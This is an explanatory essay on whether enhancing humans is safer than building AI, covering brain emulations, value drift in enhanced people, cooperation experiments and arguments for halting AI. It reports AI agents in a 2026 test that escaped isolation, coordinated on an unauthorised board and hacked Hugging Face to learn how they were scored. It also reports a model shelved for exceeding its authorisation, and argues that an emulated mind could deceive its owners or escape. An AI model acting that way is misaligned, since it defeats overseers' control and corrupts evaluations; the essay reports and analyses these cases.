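The first copies would be far too expensive for this. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation on 28,000 chips would cost $56,000 an hour. If memory became ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the cost would fall a thousandfold, to $56 an hour, in about 14 years.

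Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how competition might change the copies' loyalties. Suppose the members of one group of copies agree to stop running when their tasks are finished, while the members of another insist on continuing. The first group can give all its hardware to new work, so it will tend to win contracts and grow. Over time, competition favours groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole. Shulman thinks such groups could override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. A police force of copies of one trusted person might enforce a treaty that rival governments would otherwise break, although every officer would have the same fault if that trust was misplaced.

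The copies might also suffer. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares conscious software to human infants deliberately engineered to have mental disabilities for research. The comparison fits early emulations well, since they would probably be damaged people. *Can software suffer?* (2014) discusses Sandberg's article on the ethics of emulation. Sandberg also asks whether stopping an emulation counts as killing it if someone can restart it later.

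This weakens the case for safety through testing. It would be monstrous to offer anyone with rights a thousand bribes, erase their memory each time and edit their brain when they fail the test. An emulation with full legal rights could refuse such tests. One without rights would have good reason to deceive its owners or escape, even if it had started out kind.

### Whose computers would it run on?

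Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much of the danger depends on computer security. If owners can stop other people from stealing their computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe, and developing it openly looks safer still. If theft is easy, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse. A thief with a copy of a weapons scientist could question her in private and restart her whenever she refused to answer, and the original copy's owners might never know.

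They also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slow processors would make its effects more gradual. That advantage has been shrinking. Sandberg and Bostrom expected plenty of warning if computing power was the last obstacle, since emulated mice would come well before emulated people. If scanning or interpretation was the last obstacle, powerful enough computers would already exist, and human emulations could arrive suddenly. Zanichelli and colleagues now find that a lack of data limits the models more fundamentally than hardware does, which suggests a sudden arrival.

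How sudden the change would be depends on how much detail the simulation needs. If simulating spikes and connections were enough, a company with a million of the chips described above could run about 36 copied brains at normal speed. If the simulation had to track the electrical state of every part of each neuron, the same chips would run one brain at a tenth of normal speed, and everyone else would have years to prepare.

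An emulation would have the dangers of software from the start, because whoever controls the file could copy or alter it, and it could be stolen. It would be as safe as a person only if the scan captured whatever makes that person decent and the people running it gave it no reason to turn against them. Laws could settle how emulations must be treated decades before anyone scans a human brain. Capturing a person's decency depends on research into learning and brain chemistry, and that research could let AI developers build a brain-like system before anyone can copy a person faithfully.

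## Would enhanced people keep human values?

People who prefer enhancement to AI usually argue that an enhanced person would be more trustworthy than an equally capable AI. In their view, people already care about one another, and enhancement changes what someone can do far more than what they want. An AI's developers, by contrast, have to create its motives through training, and they can't yet tell reliably whether they have succeeded.

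The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Developers train language models on human writing, which gives the models human characters to imitate, although emergent misalignment shows how easily further training can bring out the nasty ones. The claims that human motives are safe and that enhancement would leave them unchanged also need testing.

### Are human motives safe?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks humans have safety problems too. In a comment quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, he suggests thinking of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". On this view, people have been shown to be safe only in a narrow range of situations.

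Dai expects human values to fail under what machine-learning researchers call distributional shift, when a system meets inputs unlike its training data. A self-driving car trained on dry roads, for example, may fail in snow. Our moral instincts developed in small groups of people with roughly equal power, and someone who quickly becomes far more able than everyone else no longer lives in those conditions.

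He gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? Does saving the game first help if the player never intends to resume it? What if identical copies of the creatures are living on other computers? Gut feelings don't settle these questions. Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

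Dai also worries about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. For people, these might include an irresistible form of entertainment or a persuasive but false moral argument. He thinks manipulators have an advantage because they can easily check whether the target has accepted the new belief. Defenders have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which is much harder.

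Greater intelligence could help people spot bad arguments, but it could also help them invent better excuses for what they already want to do. A revolutionary with a grand theory of society might conclude that a whole class of people has to die, and only a gut feeling that killing is wrong might stop him. Dai thinks instinct and reasoning check each other. Strengthening reasoning but not instinct might weaken instinct's check on reasoning, because a cleverer person could more easily argue their way past their conscience.

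This shows that human motives don't guarantee safety, but not that an AI's motives are any better. People have used moral reasoning fairly well in situations our ancestors never met, such as living among ten million strangers. Dai also based his analogy on the known failures of machine learning, so AI systems have the same weaknesses. He hopes developers will one day design an AI safer than people, but nobody has done it yet.

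### What very able people have done

Gustave Gilbert, an American prison psychologist, gave an intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis before their trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128, which about 1 person in 32 reaches. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews, scored 141. Hermann Göring scored 138. Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister whom the court acquitted, had the highest score, 143.

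These scores show that high intelligence won't stop someone from helping to run a murderous state. They don't show that intelligence made anyone cruel. People who reach the top of a government tend to be cleverer than average anyway, and convicted criminals as a group score below average.

Ability can also make a small group much more dangerous. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult could make sarin because it had recruited trained chemists, and one of the men who released it was a heart surgeon.

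Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who had entered Harvard at 16, killed three people in a bombing campaign that lasted 17 years. Göring was probably no more intelligent than Kaczynski, but he had the power of a state and did far more harm. The danger therefore depends on how much harm people with bad motives can do, as well as on their share of the population. If enhancement halved that share but made each of the remaining people ten times as effective, the expected harm would rise fivefold.

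### Does intelligence make people cooperate?

Laboratory games provide better evidence about ordinary differences in ability. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) describe a series of games they ran with 792 people. In the main experiment, they gave volunteers a reasoning test and sorted them into sessions of higher and lower scorers without telling them why. Each volunteer played a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner. The table shows how many units a player earned in each round.

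| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

After every round there was a 75% chance that the same two people would play again. If they didn't, each player got a new partner.

Higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, cooperation rose to 80–90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

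A calculation shows why cooperation pays in this game. With a 75% chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 units, while defecting throughout earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, so cooperation gains 67. If the partner always defects, a player who tries cooperating once loses 13 units, by earning 12 instead of 25. When $p$ is the chance that the partner is the cooperative kind, cooperation pays if

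$$67p > 13(1-p),$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 16%.

Proto and colleagues also tried a version with only a 50% chance of another round, so a pair played two rounds on average and $p$ had to be above 38%. In all but one session, both groups now cooperated at similarly low rates. The researchers concluded that more intelligent people do not cooperate unconditionally. When they sorted other volunteers by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable ones cooperated more at first, but the difference faded.

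Intelligence seems to have helped mainly by making people more consistent. In the researchers' model, the probability of choosing the worse of two actions is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much worse it is by the player's own standards, and $\lambda$ is larger for more intelligent players. With $\Delta = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 cuts the error rate from 27% to 5%. This is good news for the claim that intelligence changes ability more than motive, although the model assumes that the player's standards stay fixed. It also implies that a more intelligent person with selfish aims would make fewer mistakes in pursuing them.

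People may behave worse when they know they have the advantage. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) had 100 people play the same dilemma and told some of them roughly how their score compared with their partner's. Being told this reduced the higher scorer's odds of cooperating on the first move by almost 80%, a drop in probability of about 12.5 percentage points. The lower scorers earned about 2.3 units less in the opening rounds.

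In another game, two players earned nothing unless they coordinated, but each preferred a different way of doing it. Higher scorers who knew about their advantage pushed harder for their preferred outcome. They yielded more when the payoffs were more unequal, perhaps because they expected more resistance.

The higher scorers in the dilemma may have had no ill will and just expected their partners to make mistakes. But enhanced people would usually know that they were enhanced, so this experiment probably resembles their situation more closely than the anonymous one does.

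### When treatment changes what people want

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease show that a brain treatment can change a person's motives. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists to help patients move. These drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward, and some patients who take them develop impulse control disorders, in which they compulsively gamble, shop, eat or seek sex.

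*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of such disorders in 15.4% of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took the drugs, compared with 6.9% of 217 who didn't. The study didn't assign patients to the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Other studies strengthen the case that the drugs are responsible. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 Parkinson's patients had an impulse control disorder, compared with 1.6% of 179 people without the disease, and the risk rose with the dose of agonists. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of the behaviours were more common among people still taking the drugs than among those who had stopped.

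Estimates of how often the disorders occur depend heavily on how researchers define and look for them. About 45% of patients in the European survey reported at least one of the behaviours, but that includes excessive hobbies and binge eating. Only 4.2% reported pathological gambling. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) found estimates from 2.6% to 34.8% in their review, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, and warned that the disorders can lead to legal, criminal and family problems.

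Suppose a careful accountant takes one of these drugs and gambles away his family's savings. This is a clear case of value drift, since the idea would have horrified him a year earlier. He may still do his job well, and an IQ test probably wouldn't detect the change. An enhancement trial that measured only intelligence could miss a similar change in its participants.

Deep brain stimulation has mixed effects. *Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders (ICDs) and Factors Associated with Their Development* compared 181 Parkinson's patients with and without the disorders, and found that patients with stimulators reported less binge eating. This may be because doctors can often reduce a patient's drugs after the operation.

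Brain stimulation can also cause mania. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. His doctors switched it off, which left him calm but bedridden, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He accepted the change while he was calm, so this isn't quite value drift, but it shows that people may knowingly trade some of their character for an ability they badly want.

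Parkinson's damages the dopamine system, so healthy people might react differently. But some people who take the same drugs for restless legs syndrome also develop these disorders. The risk should concern anyone planning to enhance adults with drugs, implants or gene edits, since any of these could affect the brain's reward circuits.

A child born from a selected or edited embryo has no earlier values to lose, but her parents and teachers have to pass theirs on to her, which may be harder than usual. Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement, but his *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that human intelligence amplification (HIA) could increase the danger from AI. He doesn't believe all of them, though he says some give him pause. One possibility he lists is that adults might struggle to teach enhanced children ethics, give them suitable company or notice when they were lying, because society has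 no experience of raising such people.

He also worries about who would use the technology first. Parents willing to ignore warnings about an experimental procedure might be unusually reckless or overconfident, and might teach their children to be the same. The children could also grow up bitter if other people persecuted them. He compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without the self-control.

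Adults who volunteer for enhancement have already shown how they behave, so a clinic could treat only those with a long record of decency, much as the developers of an emulation could choose whom to scan. This screening wouldn't work for embryos, which have no record of behavior. Benson-Tilsen thinks selecting people this way would be mostly impractical and ethically fraught, so he assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone.

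Keeping one's values isn't always good. An eighteenth-century slave owner who became much wiser might free his slaves, which his earlier self would have rejected. An enhancement that guaranteed no change in values would also rule out moral progress.

### Seven standard deviations out

The evidence about natural intelligence covers a narrow range. A random sample of 792 people would include only about one person more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers have followed people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on reasoning tests as children, and most have had successful, conventional careers. But a career is weak evidence of how someone would use power that nobody else could check.

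Extrapolating from ordinary people to someone 7 SD above average in intelligence means assuming, with little evidence, that the same pattern holds. Suppose intelligence had a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 with some measure of decency. If the relationship were linear, people at 7 SD would be on average 1.4 SD more decent than the general population, and about 92% of them would be more decent than the average person. But a study of 792 people would produce almost the same results if the relationship reversed above 3 SD.

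Enhancement could also change people's behavior by removing a selfish reason to cooperate. Cooperation was the better strategy in the prisoner's dilemma because a partner could retaliate. Against someone who never retaliates, a player who defects in four rounds earns 4 × 50 = 200 units, compared with 192 for cooperating. A person far more capable than everyone around them might be able to hide a betrayal or make retaliation impossible. Intelligent self-interest would then favor defection, and other people's safety would depend on whether the person cared about them.

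Enhancing people within the natural range, say up to an IQ of 160, would therefore be much less risky than enhancing them to 205. Societies already live with people at 160 and know roughly what to expect of them. Someone at 205 might well be kind, but there are no people at that level to test this prediction on.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave people good reason to distrust the motives of AI systems. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

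METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. That is less alarming than a wish to hurt people, but it would still be a serious offence for a person to break into a company to find out how an exam would be marked.

Another OpenAI model had a related fault. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

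People in trusted jobs do much better than these agents did. About four million Americans hold security clearances, and courts convict only a handful of them of espionage in a typical year. The comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because their test involved hacking, spies often escape detection, and misconduct by 700 agents running on similar software is more like one bad decision repeated many times than 700 separate crimes. Even after a very generous correction for all this, a large gap would remain.

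Other evidence is encouraging. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September 2026, as "low". That rating deserves some scepticism because the company was grading its own product. A low rating also doesn't prove that a model has good motives, since it may pose little risk because it can't do much damage or because people watch it closely. AI systems used as automated researchers have had some success in reducing alignment failures. If that continues, developers could correct faults in AI much faster than anyone could correct them in people. But automated researchers can only reduce failures they can measure, and the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody knows how to measure.

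For now, the evidence suggests that enhanced people are more likely than AIs to hold human values, provided that the enhancement is modest and doesn't alter the brain's reward system. This evidence comes from particular models and could soon be outdated. It also can't tell us how the two would compare at the highest levels of ability.

### Checks on a person and checks on a machine

People don't rely on good motives alone to keep one another safe. An enhanced criminal would still have one body and need to sleep. She would have to persuade other people to help her, and any of them might go to the police. She could also lose her freedom or her money in court. Even if she seized power, she would eventually die. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union until his death in 1953, and his successors began releasing prisoners within weeks.

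The need for accomplices is a strong protection when people make up their own minds. Suppose a coup needs five people, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to join. The chance that all five agree is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. If the five are copies of one AI that always make the same choice, the chance is 10%. Real copies aren't that uniform, as the 500 or so agents that didn't join the attack on Hugging Face show. Enhanced people might not be fully independent either. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of them could form a close community, share the same mistakes and stop correcting one another.

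Regulators would also have more time to respond to enhanced people than to AI, because enhanced people would arrive over decades and would commit any crimes at roughly human speed. By contrast, a reviewer who spent one minute on each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would need 29 working weeks. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) warns that human institutions adapt too slowly for existing systems to make AI safe by default. Its example is commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights but took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre a hundredfold.

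These protections would weaken as enhanced people became more capable. Police officers and judges would have to detect lies by someone who understood the evidence much better than they did. People edited for intelligence might also be edited for long life, so a tyrant could stay in power longer. An enhanced person could also hire people or run AI agents, which would remove most of the limits of having one body.

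AI developers have other safeguards. They can test a model before release, retrain it if it fails, and switch it off without legal proceedings. OpenAI, for example, found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public and shelved the model. No one could do this to an enhanced teenager who did badly on a test of character, and it would be wrong to try.

The safeguards for AI work only while its developers control every copy, because they can't retrain or switch off a stolen one. An enhanced person can't be copied, so a court that jails one for a serious crime can be confident that no copy is still free.

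## Would enhancing people first reduce the danger from AI?

Even well-meaning enhanced people would add to the danger if they sped up AI development more than alignment research. The best-known supporters of enhancement want AI development stopped first, so that enhanced people can't speed it up.

### Halt AI, then enhance the researchers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes instead that governments shut down the companies building the most advanced AI, and that a large number of enhanced researchers then spend years or decades working out alignment.

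Yudkowsky and Soares think people today are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't think it is unsolvable. They also think a researcher's belief in having solved it is very poor evidence that it has been solved. They compare such researchers to alchemists, who thought they knew how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that feeling from actual knowledge. People can usually recover from such mistakes, and an alchemist who fails can try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with superintelligence.

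Some advocates of enhancement hope that people a step or two more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, or favouring evidence they liked, and correct for it. These people would still make many mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. The model is Einstein, who got general relativity right from very little evidence, decades before satellite clocks confirmed it.

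A little probability shows why this matters so much. Let $p$ be the share of proposed solutions that would work, $t$ the chance that researchers feel sure of one that works, and $f$ the chance that they feel sure of one that would fail. When they feel sure, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With the invented values $p$ = 1%, $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 30%, a confident team is right only about 3% of the time. Improving its ideas so that $p$ rises to 10% would increase this to 25%. Cutting $f$ to 1% instead would increase it to 48%. Doing both would increase it to 91%, which still leaves a one in eleven chance of a fatal mistake.

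It isn't clear that greater ability would reduce $f$. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly reply that neither man was enhanced, but that also means nobody has observed the improvement they are counting on.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve the alignment problem. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject this, arguing that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would at least start with ordinary human motives. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, and they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with well-designed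 incentives.

They call enhancement one of several routes worth funding, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They are much more confident in the halt, and insist that enhancement can't run alongside an AI race, because even people well beyond Einstein's level couldn't build a safe superintelligence in six years while the rest of the industry was building an unsafe one. They add that someone who dislikes enhancement can still support the halt and argue about enhancement afterwards.

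A halt would also delay whatever cures AI might find. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that biomedical research and narrow medical AI could continue, and that a rogue superintelligence would kill the sick along with everyone else. Their case for a halt can hold even if the risk is much lower than the near-certainty they assume. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The halt would therefore save more lives than it lost if it removed that 1% risk, but not if it only postponed it.

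### Why would today's intelligence be the safest?

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would probably help even without a guaranteed halt. He gave his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* in November 2025, starting with the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to identify people who prefer the status quo only because it is the status quo.

To apply the test to AI, we first ask whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. Benson-Tilsen says it wouldn't. An opponent of enhancement who agrees, but thinks more intelligence would be worse, must believe that humanity already happens to be at the safest level, which would be quite a coincidence. Benson-Tilsen concludes that raising intelligence probably makes people safer, though he admits that this isn't really a proof.

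Enhancing people first might not reduce the danger from AI. If nobody had an IQ above 130, advanced AI might not be built for centuries. The most dangerous level of human intelligence may be the one at which people can build superintelligence but can't control it. If humanity is near that level, either lower or higher intelligence might reduce the danger, but a small increase could make things worse before a larger one made them better.

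Benson-Tilsen himself replied to the charge of coincidence in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026). He argued that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in people could weaken whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technology. This objection applies to fast change, and enhancement that came only through new births would be slow. If 1% of the world's babies were enhanced from 2035 onwards, they would make up about one person in 300 by 2060. A treatment that worked on adults could spread much faster, so the objection would apply to it more strongly.

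His other arguments for enhancement concern what a cleverer population would do:

- It would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing things.
- It would be richer, and would have more time and money to spend on watching AI developers and negotiating treaties.
- Its AI researchers would see the danger sooner. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and Benson-Tilsen expects very clever researchers to react to AGI in the same way.
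- Even researchers who didn't see it would find it hard to keep going if people who were obviously cleverer and better informed nearly all told them to stop.

The argument from wealth is the weakest of these. Some of the world's richest companies are paying for AI development, and wealth hasn't reduced their interest in it. The argument from social pressure is stronger because it requires only a large and visible majority of enhanced people to be wise, not all of them.

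A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) doubts that such a majority would form. The commenter says that intelligence and good judgement about AI seem more or less independent, and that millions of people are smarter than Donald Trump but aren't president. A few thousand geniuses wouldn't automatically hold power, so their good sense might have little effect on the people who do.

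### Which work would speed up most?

Benson-Tilsen also looked for reasons to abandon his own project. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI research roughly into two kinds. "Red" research applies far more computing power to ideas that already work, while "blue" research looks for new ideas, often using only an ordinary computer.

Enhancement would directly help Blue research more, because it lacks ideas that are hard to come up with. This is a problem because governments can detect a giant data centre by its chips and electricity use, but can't easily detect a few people thinking. Red research would also gain, by hiring enhanced people. It offers money and status, and it still attracts able people after years of public warnings about AI. Its leaders might also hurry if they expected enhanced people to replace or stop them.

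Alignment research might make poorer use of the same talent. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons:

- AI developers can run an experiment and see whether the system improved. The worst alignment problems may appear only in an actual AGI, so today's experiments reveal less about them.
- A new training method can be combined with many existing designs, so one discovery leads to others. Progress in alignment more often consists of learning why an approach can't work.
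- Many developers can work side by side, whereas an alignment researcher first has to understand the known obstacles.
- Alignment relies more on traits such as patience, humility and a willingness to drop interesting ideas that don't help.

He compares the obstacles to those in P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of methods can't settle it, and a newcomer who hasn't learned those results will probably waste years on a method they rule out. Adding a hundred such newcomers would mostly mean more people making the same mistake.

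He therefore thinks alignment gains mainly from extremely able people, while AI development also gains from the merely very able. Even small enhancements, if widely shared, would increase the number of extremely able people by a larger factor than the number of very able people. The half-SD rise that would make people above 160 seven times as common would only triple the number above 130.

Enhancement may help regulation least of all. Campaigners already know how to explain the dangers of AGI but lack time and staff. Voters and ministers, nearly all of them unenhanced, would still need time to take the warning in. Meanwhile, the people they were trying to regulate would be getting cleverer. Benson-Tilsen worries about a tipping point after which AI researchers could evade the rules as easily as people now evade copyright law.

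His general reply in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that each of these problems is a reason for more brainpower. If society keeps steering clever people into dangerous work, someone has to work out how to stop it, and nobody has managed that yet. This is partly fair, but he could say the same about any harm that intelligence caused. It also ignores timing, because the people who might fix society's incentives would grow up at the same time as the people who would follow those incentives into dangerous work.

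### Two clocks

The argument about speed is easier to follow with numbers. Say that dangerous AI needs $C$ more years of work at the present pace, and that alignment needs $A$ years, where $A$ is larger than $C$. Enhancement makes AI research $s_C$ times faster and alignment research $s_A$ times faster. Alignment is ready first only if

$$\frac{A}{s_A} < \frac{C}{s_C}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{s_A}{s_C} > \frac{A}{C}.$$

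If dangerous AI is 10 years away ($C$ = 10) and alignment is 20 years away ($A$ = 20), enhancement has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AI for alignment to come first. If it doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and alignment in 10, so AI still comes first and everyone has five years less. The commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* treats this equal speed-up as the natural starting assumption, under which humanity reaches the same outcome sooner.

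| Case | Dangerous AI ready | Alignment ready | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | Year 10 | Year 20 | AI |
| Both twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | AI |
| AI twice as fast, alignment 1.5 times | Year 5 | Year 13.3 | AI |
| AI 1.2 times as fast, alignment three times | Year 8.3 | Year 6.7 | Alignment |
| Six-year halt on AI, no enhancement | Year 16 | Year 20 | AI |
| Six-year halt on AI, both twice as fast | Year 11 | Year 10 | Alignment |

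Enhancing people could speed up alignment research more than AI development because alignment is a much smaller field. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 100,000 on AI development, and each enhanced person does the work of 20 ordinary researchers. If 100 enhanced people join alignment and 1,000 join AI development, alignment research becomes three times as fast and AI development only 1.2 times as fast, even though AI development gained ten times as many enhanced people. These figures are made up, and they assume that researchers' contributions simply add together, which Benson-Tilsen doubts in the case of alignment. But the example shows that knowing which field most enhanced people would join isn't enough to determine which would speed up more.

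The later enhanced people start work, the more they have to speed up alignment relative to AI. If they start in year 5, alignment has 15 years of work left and AI has 5, so they have to speed up alignment more than 3 times as much as AI. If they start in year 8, it has to be more than 6 times as much. After year 10 they are too late because AI has already been built, so it matters a lot when each enhancement method arrives.

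The model also treats the two kinds of work as separate, and they may not be. Benson-Tilsen notes that building an aligned AI probably requires most of the advances needed to build an unaligned one. In the extreme case, the makers of the aligned AI have to do everything the reckless developers do and then ten more years of safety work. Speeding up the safety work would not put them ahead, because the reckless developers can stop earlier. It would only help to keep people from using the AI before the safety work is finished.

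That is the strongest reason for the halt. If enhancement makes both fields $g$ times faster, a halt that begins at once is long enough when it lasts more than

$$\frac{A - C}{g}$$

years. Without enhancement it has to last 10 years in the example, and with a doubling it has to last 5. An equal speed-up does no good in an open race, but it halves the length of time for which governments have to hold a halt together.

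Most enhanced people don't exist yet. If they are 25 years away and alignment takes 20, ordinary researchers will finish during the halt and enhancement will add nothing. The plan makes sense only if alignment is very hard. If alignment would take ordinary researchers 100 years ($A$ = 100), they would need a halt of 90 years. Enhanced people who arrived in year 25 and tripled the pace would finish in year 50, and the halt could end after about 47 years. Yudkowsky and Soares do think alignment is very hard, so their position is consistent, but they are asking governments to maintain a ban for decades, which is longer than many governments have lasted.

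Some AI research would also continue in secret during a real halt. In the original example, slowing AI research to a third of its pace would be enough, since dangerous AI would then take 30 years and alignment 20. But if enhancement doubled the speed of alignment research and quadrupled the speed of the secret research, dangerous AI would arrive after seven and a half years and alignment would not be ready until year 10. Enhancement would then have caused an otherwise successful halt to fail. Blue research is the hardest kind to police and the kind that clever people help most, so this could well happen.

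### Is intelligence what people lack?

One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145, about 11 million by the reader's estimate, are doing anything about the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of it, but the reader thought this no longer excused them. The reader concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, so enhancement could leave the shortage of such judgement unchanged while creating harder problems.

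Benson-Tilsen thinks the count is too high, because test makers set their norms in rich, healthy countries, but the objection still holds with a much smaller number. In his main reply, he guesses that strategic judgement needs high intelligence combined with other traits that nobody has identified. Extra intelligence helps people who have those traits a great deal, but it is a poor substitute for the traits in people who lack them. Hard work and the right ideas can make up some of the difference.

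If he is right, a large programme might produce few of the people it was meant to. For example, if one person in 1,000 has the missing traits, regardless of IQ, then 100,000 enhanced children would include only about 100 who had them. The other 99,900 would be very clever people with ordinary judgement, choosing among the same jobs as everyone else.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had similar doubts in 2013. He guessed that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody built dangerous AI first. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140. He also thought widespread enhancement would speed up economic growth, and he leaned, with some regret, towards thinking that slower growth improves the world's chances.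 He called these views quick sketches, and some of his colleagues disagreed with them.

Some evidence suggests that intelligence improves judgement. In forecasting tournaments that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011, more intelligent volunteers made more accurate predictions about world events, as did those who habitually looked for evidence against their own opinions. But those questions had clear answers within a year or so, unlike the question of whether humanity should build superintelligence.

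Parents can't yet select embryos for good judgement. IQ tests are cheap, so researchers have scores from hundreds of thousands of people to compare with their genes. There is no comparable test of wisdom, and another reader pointed out that developing one and collecting enough data would take far too long. The commenter on Dai's thread adds that even if parents could choose a child's personality, some might prefer a future chief executive of an AI company to a careful truth-seeker.

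### Does knowledge help attackers more than defenders?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a worry in 2008 that covers several dangers, including AI, and restated it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that harming people is much easier than helping them to the same extent. Any driver could kill several people tomorrow by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never have a chance to save that many. The World Health Organization needed ten years of work in every country to end smallpox, but someone who released a modified virus in the major airports could cause a global epidemic far sooner.

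Their explanation is that a person needs countless conditions to stay alive, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. Science makes people better at both killing and keeping others alive, but it also gives more people the means of mass killing.

The number of hands matters more than it might seem. If each of $N$ people with such means has an independent chance $q$ of using them, the chance that somebody does is

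$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

Let $q$ be one in ten million. With 1,000 people the chance of disaster is 0.01%, and with ten million it is 63%. Halving everyone's $q$ would reduce the 63% only to 39%. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement on a large scale, using biology as well as education to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. According to their critic John Harris, they even held that it should be compulsory if it were ever safe. Compulsory enhancement would give enormous power to whoever defined morality.

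In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) disputes the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at an American university in 2007, and said that hardly anyone could save 32 people as quickly. Harris replies with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could be a hero only because somebody else had supplied the bomb.

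They are right about how often the opportunities arise, but few people want to kill a crowd, and millions earn their living by keeping others alive. Since 1900, knowledge has grown enormously and average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled. That record is good evidence about ordinary harms but very little evidence about a harm that could happen only once, since nobody would be left to record it.

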